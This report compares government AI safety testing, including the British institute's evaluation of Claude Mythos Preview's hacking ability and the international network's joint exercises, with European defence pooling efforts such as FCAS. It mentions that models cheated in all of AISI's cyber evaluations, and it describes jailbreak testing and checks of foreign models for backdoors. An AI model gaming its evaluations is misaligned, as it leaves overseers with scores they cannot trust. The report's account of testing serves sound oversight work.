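# Pooling AI Evaluation and Safety Testing Among Allied Governments

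## What government AI testing involves and what pooling means

Several governments run bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could do serious harm. Most are called AI security or AI safety institutes. Their work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Britain's institute, one of the oldest, dates from November 2023, so the field is about three years old.

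Many governments want to know what a new AI model can do, but far fewer are able to find out. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. According to a commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only tester outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety. Other governments had to rely on what the British published, what Anthropic said, or what Washington might share. Later that month Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries were keen to learn from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

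These governments lack staff, tools and access. Tools are the easiest to get, since AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to write and run its tests. People who can design a hard test of, say, hacking skill are scarce, and AI companies pay them more than governments do. Access depends on the companies, most of them American, and a government cannot simply buy it.

### One evaluation, step by step

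AISI's test of Mythos Preview shows what the work involves. Testers start from a way people could be harmed and work back to the abilities a model would need to bring it about. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, calls this risk modelling. For example, testers worried about attacks on power grids or hospitals would ask whether a model can break into a computer network without human help. The risk model also determines whom testers should imitate. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, they should give the model instructions that an inexperienced person would write. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask, before modelling risks, which decision the work will inform and what result would change it.

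Testers also need access to the model. Mythos Preview was closed, so AISI could examine it only because Anthropic agreed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and test it without the developer's permission, but the download may not be available when testing begins. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their first results a week after its launch, before the downloadable version was released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Testers can also get deeper access than the public. For comparison, the two institutes ran American closed models without the system-level safeguards used in the public versions, to measure what the models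 could do rather than how often they refused.

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text called the flag. These challenges test skills one at a time. To test whether a model can combine these skills, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

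For other risks, AISI also uses automatically marked question sets, expert red teaming (specialists probing the model by hand) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Under the 2024 scheme, it starts with the quickest methods. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to one to two weeks of more manual work, and a very worrying one leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

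Much of the skill in testing goes into the next step, elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task only because it had poor instructions or too little time. Testers therefore rewrite the prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, try to break its safeguards, and build software that lets it use tools and correct its own errors. They keep practice tasks separate from scored tasks to avoid overstating the result. Results also depend heavily on the computing budget. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, on each attempt at the network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it reached that limit. The published score is therefore a minimum, and an institute with a smaller budget would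 probably have reported a lower one.

Scoring is simple where a program can check for the flag. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, a level at which no model had completed any task before April 2025. On The Last Ones the testers counted steps:

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
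| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models in the July comparison | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Written answers are harder to mark. Human experts can mark them, or a second AI model can do so using a marking guide that experts wrote, once the testers have checked the model's marks against human ones.

To compare models across many tests, the British and American institutes use an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. On their scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about 91% of the time if it were rated 400 points higher. Kimi K3's position on the scale was more uncertain than that of other models because it was based on a single set of 41 tasks. Raw scores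 can also mislead because models sometimes cheat, so someone has to check how a model got its answer. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The last step is a report, which the developer can use to repair the model. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. The report also gives ministers evidence for a decision, but it does not certify that the model is safe. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an outside tester to declare a system safe, and the Mythos findings support that. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended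 network, because its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computing in it, so the result shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

### The national institutes and their powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* tasked it with informing policy and supplying technical tools for governance and regulation. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how much therefore depends on goodwill. Citing press reports, they write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading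 American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained early access after 17 days.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The July assessment of Kimi K3 used the name CAISI, while Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), from 12 October, uses the new one. The change was very probably due to an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

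CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. It must also represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, so it might well be wary of a pool whose findings went straight to a European regulator.

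Classified work is handled separately. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This too is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Control has also been shifting towards the president's staff. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

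The other six institutes are also technical bodies, and none is a regulator. Canada's institute is part of the federal industry department and draws on the country's public research organisations. Australia's, the youngest of the six, is also part of its country's industry department. France's institute, INESIA, is a federation of existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. Japan housed its institute in a government agency for information technology, South Korea in a state electronics laboratory, and Singapore in a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea has an AI law, but the science ministry enforces it. The European Union has the clearest power to compel a developer of any member of the institutes' international network, because its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act.

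Germany was late to set up an AI safety and security institute. Its National Security Council decided to create one on 8 June 2026, and the government chose to start it as a "virtual" body inside two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security handles security, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026), a ministry spokesperson had reportedly confirmed by early August that this core was at work and in touch with its French and British counterparts. A government that had to found and staff a new agency first could hardly have done this in two months.

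The institute is to have no regulatory role, but both of its host agencies are regulators. German interest groups want it kept clearly apart from regulators so that developers will trust it with their models. Its scope is also unsettled. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, while outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Pralle and colleagues raise the option of turning the institute into a federally owned limited company, partly for reasons of pay and flexibility.

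### The Network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and build links between them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both in its own right and through the EU. Germany is not on the list, although its joint statements with Britain and France suggest it will join.

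At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here, the Network), and Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the new name as a shift from institutional safety frameworks towards comparable, scientifically grounded measurement. Governments with different views on regulation will probably find this narrower focus easier to share.

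The Network has run some joint testing exercises, but its main product is shared testing methods. It completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to define an evaluation's objective, choose tests, draw out a model's abilities, keep logs, and make results comparable by attending to settings and scoring criteria. Members also work in pairs. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings.

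### Four forms of cooperation

Armed forces have cooperated in this way for much longer, and defence planners distinguish several forms of it.

**Pooling** means putting national resources under a common arrangement that serves all members. For instance, a group of NATO allies jointly owns a fleet of AWACS radar aircraft and flies it with multinational crews.

**Sharing** means letting partners use a capability that one country still owns and controls, as the United States does when it gives allied forces access to the encrypted military GPS signal.

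**Role specialisation** means each country keeps some capabilities and relies on partners for the rest. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania maintain armies but rely on allied fighter jets to police their airspace.

**Mutual recognition** means each country accepts the others' test results without repeating the tests. Under a NATO agreement on quality assurance, a government buying equipment from a factory in an allied country can rely on that country's inspectors instead of sending its own.

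Government AI testing already includes limited forms of some of these arrangements. The Kimi K3 evaluation was a small example of pooling, in which two institutes produced one published result. Mutual recognition is further off because scores depend on the computing budget and the effort spent on elicitation, so a government needs to know how a partner produced a score before accepting it.

Sovereignty, cost and free-riding all make further pooling difficult. A government that relies on a partner's testers must trust their judgement about dangers to its own citizens, and it loses its source of information about new models whenever the partner loses access to them. The cost recurs because tests must be replaced as models improve. AISI expects that simulated networks without defences will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it is already planning harder ones. Governments are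 also tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying a common benefit while contributing less than it is worth to them, since any government could read the Mythos findings without paying.

Secrecy may be the most awkward problem for pooling. Detailed risk models often draw on highly sensitive information about how people could cause harm and who might do so. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would still withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, both to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of models' training data. Withholding the questions would also leave partners unable to check the answers.

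## What European defence pooling achieved and where it failed

European governments have faced the same problems of sovereignty, cost and secrecy in defence for more than thirty years, and they still buy most of their equipment alone. *Solving Europe's Defense Dilemma*, published in 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS, names air transport and air-to-air refuelling as successful joint efforts, and naval equipment as one of the areas where governments could have cooperated and did not. CSIS found that European countries were spending more on defence and cooperating less, despite three decades of initiatives meant to bring them together.

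### Pooling and Sharing, Smart Defence and the Code of Conduct

The two best-known initiatives followed the 2008 financial crisis, which led European governments to cut their defence budgets. SWP, a Berlin research institute, observed in 2012 that EU members had more frigates and fighter aircraft than they needed but too little capacity for refuelling and reconnaissance. This was mainly because each country planned its forces around its own preferences and traditions. If governments shared what they had and bought the rest together, they might fill those gaps without spending more.

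In November 2010 Germany and Sweden circulated a "food for thought" paper on closer military cooperation, and the EU launched Pooling and Sharing the next month. According to the Jacques Delors Institute (2013), the idea entered EU thinking once it was clear that member states lacked the political will for much deeper integration in security and defence. The programme was therefore partly a substitute for a political agreement that the EU could not reach. In February 2011 NATO's secretary general announced a similar programme, Smart Defence. *As the EU Said at the NATO Summit* (Biscop, 2012) describes the origins of the two as closely linked.

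NATO formally launched Smart Defence at its Chicago summit in May 2012. By then its members had fought an air war over Libya, in which European forces had relied on the United States for refuelling and other support. CSIS cites the war as a cause of both initiatives. But the war began only in March 2011, so it probably explains the urgency in Chicago better than it explains the original idea.

EU defence ministers adopted a Code of Conduct on Pooling and Sharing in November 2012. It asked governments to consider cooperation from the start of national planning and to give joint projects more protection from budget cuts. The code was voluntary and carried no penalties. Later schemes, such as Permanent Structured Cooperation, added formally binding commitments. In November 2026 ministers approved a defence review that again urges governments to consider cooperation while they are still planning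 a capability, rather than after each has defined its own needs (Nordic Defence Sector, *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation*, 2026). This repetition, fourteen years later, suggests that governments had not followed the code.

### The 35% benchmark

The main measure of results is older than either initiative. The European Defence Agency is the EU body that helps member states develop military capabilities together. In 2007 its ministerial board agreed that 35% of members' spending on new equipment should go to European collaborative projects. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2020-2021* (2022) gives the share for each year from 2005:

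| Year | Share | Year | Share | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 19% | 2011 | 25% | 2017 | 20% |
| 2006 | 18% | 2012 | 16% | 2018 | 16% |
| 2007 | 18% | 2013 | 12% | 2019 | 13% |
| 2008 | 22% | 2014 | 19% | 2020 | 11% |
| 2009 | 21% | 2015 | 18% | 2021 | 18% |
| 2010 | 19% | 2016 | 21% | | |

The best year for joint spending was 2011. Pooling and Sharing is unlikely to have caused this, since governments usually pay for equipment years after they decide to buy it. The steep fall over the next two years is hard to interpret because only some member states have reported their joint spending since 2012.

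The missing reports also make the 18% figure for 2021 a minimum. The agency compared €7.9 billion of joint purchases with about €43 billion of total equipment purchases. The total covers all 26 countries that then belonged to the agency, but only 14 reported joint purchases, so the calculation counts the other 12 as having made none. Reaching the target would have required about €7 billion of unreported joint purchases by those 12, which is a lot but not impossible if one of them was a big spender. The increase from 2020 to 2021 also partly reflects more countries reporting, since only 11 had supplied figures the year before.

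Reporting did not improve quickly. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2022* (2023) states that members systematically tend to under-report cooperation. Only 12 of 27 members supplied figures for 2024, too few for the agency to analyse. The agency's *Defence Data 2024-2025* (2025) nevertheless states that members have never reached 35% since data collection began.

The latest share, for 2025, is 11%, based on reports from 19 countries. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) also gives 24%, but that figure includes cooperation with non-EU partners, which the 35% target excludes. Individual countries' shares ranged from zero to 55%. The agency has also revised its older figures, and the new series peaks at 33%, so the 2025 share is not strictly comparable with the table above.

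Joint buying seems to have grown in absolute terms, but more slowly than national buying. Members spent €115 billion on equipment in 2025, and 11% of that would be about €12.7 billion, well above the 2021 figure even after inflation. The EU now has a harder goal of 40% joint procurement by 2027, according to *EU joint defence procurement*, a European Parliament briefing (Tothova and Clapp, 2026). If the EU counts this in the same way as the older benchmark, the share would have to more than triple in two years.

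The benchmark also counts only purchases. It leaves out the hours that one country's troops spend in another's transport aircraft, and common technical standards, which may do more than a joint purchase to help armies fight together. CSIS suggests tracking those standards along with cooperation treaties and participation in multinational units. The benchmark also doesn't measure the quality of joint projects, and an overpriced aircraft that arrives late raises the share more than a cheaper one that arrives on time.

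### The economic case and Mölling's objection

The economic case for pooling rests mainly on scale. If three countries that each need 100 armoured vehicles agree on one model, they pay for one design instead of three and spread its cost over 300 vehicles. Tothova and Clapp add that joint buyers can bargain harder, that large orders help manufacturers plan, and that forces with the same equipment can work together more easily. They cite studies suggesting that meeting the EU's benchmarks could save several billion euros a year.

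EU armed forces certainly have duplication to remove. CSIS cites a 2017 assessment that they had 178 types of weapon system, compared with 30 in the United States, on half the American budget. The savings from pooling are less certain. The estimates remain projections because members have never met the 35% target. Joint projects also add costs, because governments duplicate facilities so that each gets some of the work and need multinational offices to manage the projects.

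Christian Mölling, then a researcher at SWP, thought the economic argument plausible but incomplete. In *Pooling and Sharing in the EU and NATO* (2012), he wrote that governments were praising pooling as "a kind of technocratic miracle cure" for their growing inability to act militarily. Pooling necessarily curtails sovereignty, and governments had not worked out how to accept that. For example, a country that gives up its own tanker aircraft to save money cannot send fighters on a long mission unless the partners who fly the tankers agree.

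Governments are well aware of this risk. CSIS calls the result a "specialization dilemma", in which governments know they would gain from role specialisation but are too reluctant to pursue it. They often lose capabilities anyway, by default, because of political or industrial problems at home.

Mölling also argued that pooling does not replace investment. Ten countries without tankers have nothing to pool until someone buys the aircraft. Members would still have to agree on when and why to use what they share. Mölling wanted governments to resolve these political questions before looking for more projects.

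Events have largely supported the argument about investment. EU members' spending on equipment and defence research reached €134 billion in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed their priorities. National purchases still dominated, so most of Europe's new equipment is coming from larger national budgets. The sovereignty argument is harder to assess. It explains why governments are reluctant to pool, but several share transport and tanker aircraft, so they sometimes accept the loss of control.

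### The Future Combat Air System

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. Its centrepiece was a stealth fighter to replace France's Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040. Drones would fly alongside it, and a "combat cloud" would pass data between aircraft, drones and sensors. *Germany, France scrap joint fighter jet program* (Tamsut, 2026) puts the cost at more than €100 billion.

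France and Germany seemed to complement each other as partners in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). *FCAS*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, explains that France can develop a fighter and its engine but is short of money, while Germany has a growing defence budget but has not built a fighter on its own since 1945. RUSI nevertheless describes FCAS as primarily a political project, launched in 2017 when defence budgets were tight and Franco-German relations needed a reset.

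The fighter bargain also depended partly on a joint tank that the two countries were planning. Germany saw the tank as necessary to preserve its tank industry, so German politicians accepted compromises on the aircraft to keep the tank project going. Then European rearmament brought German tank makers their strongest growth in decades, and Germany no longer needed to compromise.

The companies argued from the start about workshare, meaning who would design and build which parts. Dassault Aviation, the French maker of the Rafale, led work on the fighter, with Airbus as its main partner. Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted what it called "interdependency", according to SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026). Dassault wanted Airbus to be a subcontractor.

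Intellectual property made this harder. Companies designing an aircraft together need access to some of each other's existing technology, but Dassault and Airbus sell rival fighters. FCAS moved into its second stage of concept and technology work in 2022 only after top political leaders intervened to settle workshare and access to existing designs.

The two governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither capability. Such requirements affect the whole design. A carrier aircraft, for instance, needs a stronger undercarriage and must stay within the ship's weight limits. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said on a podcast that a nuclear-capable jet was "not what we currently need in the German military" (DW's *Faltering fighter jet deal casts doubt on EU defense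 plans* (2026)).

By then the project had stalled. It was due to enter a more advanced development phase in 2025, but Dassault and Airbus did not submit the necessary bids. Officials and ministers failed to break the deadlock that summer and autumn. The governments promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one, and another attempt in April 2026 failed. On 5 June, Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed to give up the joint fighter, and they announced the decision three days later.

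Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* reports that Dassault will develop a French jet alone, while Airbus, Thales and Indra continue with the combat cloud. The combat cloud lets different aircraft exchange data, so the partners can use it without agreeing on a single aircraft.

AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* (2026) cites a German official who said the leaders had concluded that the companies would not be able to agree. That account is convenient for the governments, but Tamsut names differing requirements as the most important dispute, and the governments set those requirements. Even if Dassault and Airbus had agreed on every work package, they would still have had to design one aircraft for two different jobs.

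The companies' independence mattered too. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) concludes that governments have few tools when a defence company prefers to work alone. France and Germany did not have enough leverage over the companies, even as the intended customers.

### Why joint use has been easier than joint development

Sharing existing equipment avoids most of these disputes. The performance of an aircraft that already flies is known, and its cost is fairly predictable. Governments mainly have to agree on who may use it, when, and at what price, as the members of the European Air Transport Command do for their transport aircraft. Companies don't have to give their designs to rivals, and governments don't have to predict what their air forces will need in 2040.

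Joint purchases of finished designs have some of the same advantages, because buyers know what they are getting and latecomers can join without redesigning the product. In 2024 the EU contributed €60 million to each of five such purchases, together worth more than €11 billion. In one, France led nine countries in buying Mistral 3 air defence missiles. Governments have since begun to open existing contracts to one another through a European Defence Agency platform, encouraged by EU loans that usually require at least two countries to buy together.

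The Eurofighter shows that joint development can also succeed. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed it together, and it became a mainstay of their air forces. France belonged to the original group, but Dassault preferred to build its own aircraft, which became the Rafale. CSIS concludes from the Eurofighter and the A400M transport aircraft that the largest joint developments have happened when several countries prioritised the same requirement at the same time.

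A newer fighter project offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Britain, Italy and Japan have worked on the Global Combat Air Programme since December 2022. In June 2026 Chatham House judged it to be on surer footing than FCAS, with its governance agreed and some work under way. But the British Treasury reportedly worries that costs will be hard to control, and RUSI notes concerns about funding and the pace of work. The three countries have not yet shown that they can finish an aircraft.

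Joint use can fail as well. The EU's battle groups are multinational units made up of national troops, so nobody had to invent anything to create them. According to CSIS, the EU's experience with them shows that setting up and running a multinational command can be prohibitively expensive.

Comparing transport aircraft with fighters is also a little unfair, because most countries want roughly the same thing from a transport aircraft, while a fighter has to suit a particular military strategy. CSIS observes that governments cooperate more easily on items such as clothing and medical supplies than on missiles, ships and aircraft, where cooperation would bring much larger gains. Whether members have similar needs therefore probably matters more than whether the equipment already exists. Existing equipment still helps, because it exposes differences early. France and Germany could each picture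 a different aircraft for years while FCAS was only a design.

### How AI testing differs from defence equipment

Test results are better suited to pooling than flying hours are. Nobody can reuse an hour of flying time, but governments can copy a test result at almost no cost, so ten of them can read the same report on the same day. The ease of copying also makes it easier for governments to free-ride.

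The advantage applies only to finished results, though. Skilled testers' time is as limited as flying time. A specialist who spends two weeks probing one model cannot probe another in those weeks, so a pool would still need to decide which models and risks come first. Mölling's general point that pooling does not replace investment also applies, since governments without skilled testers do not gain any by pooling.

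Ownership mostly makes AI testing harder to pool than aircraft. Air forces own the aircraft they pool, but AI companies own the most capable closed models, so a pool could hire excellent testers and still have no access to those models. If all its members relied on one institute's access, they would all lose access when that institute did, as would have happened when the British institute was cut off from new American models in September 2026. FCAS is also discouraging, because France and Germany could not make two companies cooperate even as their future customers, and most governments have less influence over an AI developer in California.

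Governments that buy weapons jointly can bargain harder than those that buy alone. A group of governments that together represent a large market could probably also bargain somewhat harder with an AI company for access to its models. The company might also prefer one careful examination to ten overlapping requests. Governments don't need to negotiate access to open-weight models once the weights are available.

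Because AI develops quickly, governments lose less when a joint testing effort fails, but a slow effort is also less useful. Governments planned FCAS to enter service more than twenty years after its launch, so they had to agree on needs they could only guess at. AI testers work in weeks, so two institutes can test one model together, review how it went, and stop there if they disagree. France and Germany had no such easy way to find out whether they could work together.

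An AI testing pool needs to settle disputes quickly because models improve quickly. The best models' success rate on the British institute's simulated network attack roughly doubled between April and July 2026. The last deadlock over FCAS lasted about a year, from the missing bids of 2025 to the cancellation, and an AI pool's findings would lose most of their value in that time.

AI testing also gives governments much less industrial work to fight over than France and Germany had with the fighter, because it needs people, software and computing power but no production lines. There would still be some rivalry over where to put the headquarters, who leads, and which country supplies the computing power. A government with a domestic AI company might also object to foreign testers studying that company's unreleased models, much as Dassault and Airbus were wary of sharing designs.

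However, industrial work helps protect a project politically, because the companies and regions that depend on the project will defend it. Chatham House points out that defence companies know how politically difficult it is to cancel a prestigious fighter programme. An AI testing pool would employ few people and have hardly any such defenders, so a finance ministry could cut its contribution with little protest.

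Different national requirements should cause fewer problems for an AI testing pool than they did for FCAS. France and Germany needed a single aircraft that met both countries' requirements, and each extra requirement made it heavier or more expensive for both. In an AI pool, a government most worried about attacks on its power grid and another most worried about biological weapons can run different tests on the same model without making each other's tests worse. They would compete for testers' time and computing power, but they could agree on how to divide these for each model.

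## Deciding which parts of AI testing to pool

Governments can pool some parts of AI testing and handle others themselves. For each part, officials need to know what pooling it would save, what it would reveal, and whether a partner could later withdraw its contribution.

| Part | What pooling saves | What it exposes | Can a partner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and methods | Writing the same tools many times | Very little | Not copies already released, only future updates |
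| Test sets | Months of expert work | Questions that could leak or help attackers | Not copies already shared, only new tests |
| Computing power and isolated test environments | Duplicate machines and simulations | What a country tests, and the results | Yes, at once |
| Specialist staff | Competing for the same few people | Each institute's skills and gaps | Yes |
| Classified knowledge of threats | Repeated intelligence work | Sources, and a country's weak points | Only future sharing |
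| Access to models | Repeated negotiations and tests | A company's unreleased product | Yes, and so can the company or its government |
| Final judgement of risk | Little | How much risk a government will accept | Yes |

Software is the easiest part to pool. UK AISI made Inspect open source before the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Inspect gives a model its tasks and tools, logs each step and scores the outcome. Singapore's institute has a similar open-source toolkit called Moonshot. If Britain stopped maintaining Inspect, other governments could keep using and changing their copies, though someone would have to take over the upkeep.

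Test sets are riskier to share, because each additional institute that holds a copy could leak the questions. A government can limit the risk by lending a test to one partner to run, as France did with an internal hacking benchmark in early 2025. It can also run the test itself and share only the score, but then its partners cannot check the questions.

A shared computer centre would probably be of limited help, because closed models usually run on machines the developer controls. A government's own machines are useful mainly for open-weight models and for isolated environments, such as simulated company networks that a model can attack without reaching the real internet. The host of a shared centre can also switch its machines off.

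*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined how independent twelve African AI evaluation projects were. The only two it rated highly independent controlled both the design of their tests and the resources needed to run them. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on free credits from AI and cloud companies were only partly independent, because the companies could end their access. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to rerun a test. Still, a government that designs tests at home and runs them on an ally's machines could face a similar risk.

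Specialists are scarce, so sharing them could save a lot, but their governments can recall them at any time, and some work for agencies that cannot easily lend them. When the US institute tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, it had help from the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

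Testers use classified knowledge of threats to decide what to look for. A government can sometimes turn that knowledge into an unclassified task and share it with partners without explaining why the task matters. The partners then have to trust that the task is worth running.

Access to AI models has often come through agreements between one government and one company. ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes two that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after their release. Such agreements do not by themselves give allies access, and access can end abruptly, as Britain found in September 2026.

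Sharing the final judgement would save little, because most of the work is finished by then. Governments can also have good reasons to interpret the same result differently. A government with an old, poorly defended electricity grid should worry more about a model's hacking skill than one with a modern grid.

### The Network's three joint exercises

The Network has already tried pooling software, test sets and staff. Adan and colleagues found three joint testing exercises that it had published by October 2026:

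| | Pilot (November 2024) | Multilingual exercise (February 2025) | Agent exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, names withheld |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts, two hacking benchmarks | About 1,500 tasks on fraud and data leaks, 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Who ran models | US, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Britain | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |
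| US role | Joint leader | Helped analyse the hacking results | Not a participant |

In the pilot, the testers were more interested in their own procedures than in the model. They chose Meta's open-weight Llama and accepted that at least two of the benchmarks, or standard question sets, were probably too easy to tell good models apart. On one of these, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, the American team scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%, although all three had given it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

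The teams shared their code and logs to find out why. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to the way each team's software picked out the final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A reading test called SQuAD 2.0 produced a gap with a different cause. On a 100-point accuracy measure, the American team got 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. Each score correctly showed what the model could do with a different amount of help, but a minister who saw only one score would not know that it depended on the help given.

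Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of the next exercise. Members translated up to 699 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and had another AI model mark the answers. Staff from the participating institutes then checked the marks in languages they knew.

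In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. Each language was tested in a single run, and most had few markers.

The human and automated markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful help, and the automated marker had accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal issues but explained what the test would need. The automated marker passed the answer and the human failed it.

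Canada's testers found that some questions did not suit their country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Pooled tests of legal harms therefore need local checking even when the translation is perfect.

Britain led a separate strand on hacking, which tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on the benchmark lent by France. The French benchmark alone required 130,000 runs, ten for each of 13,000 prompts. This time the testers agreed on their prompts at the start and used Inspect throughout. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with making the review faster than in the pilot.

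The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools over several steps. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, led by Singapore, an agent usually passed a malicious task by refusing it and an innocent one by completing it without causing harm. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports pass rates of about 57% and 35% for the two agents in their best languages. The best rate in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, was about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

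Agents were also harder to mark. The two automated markers disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient for most languages.

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on 79 tasks from Intercode, another public benchmark, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. By contrast, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it in April 2026. A token limit that was more than enough for one generation of models can therefore be far too low for the next, so a pool would have to keep revising its common settings.

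The number of attempts at each task mattered more. On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so an institute that tried each task only once could easily have got a different score. The models also ran into bugs in the test environments, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

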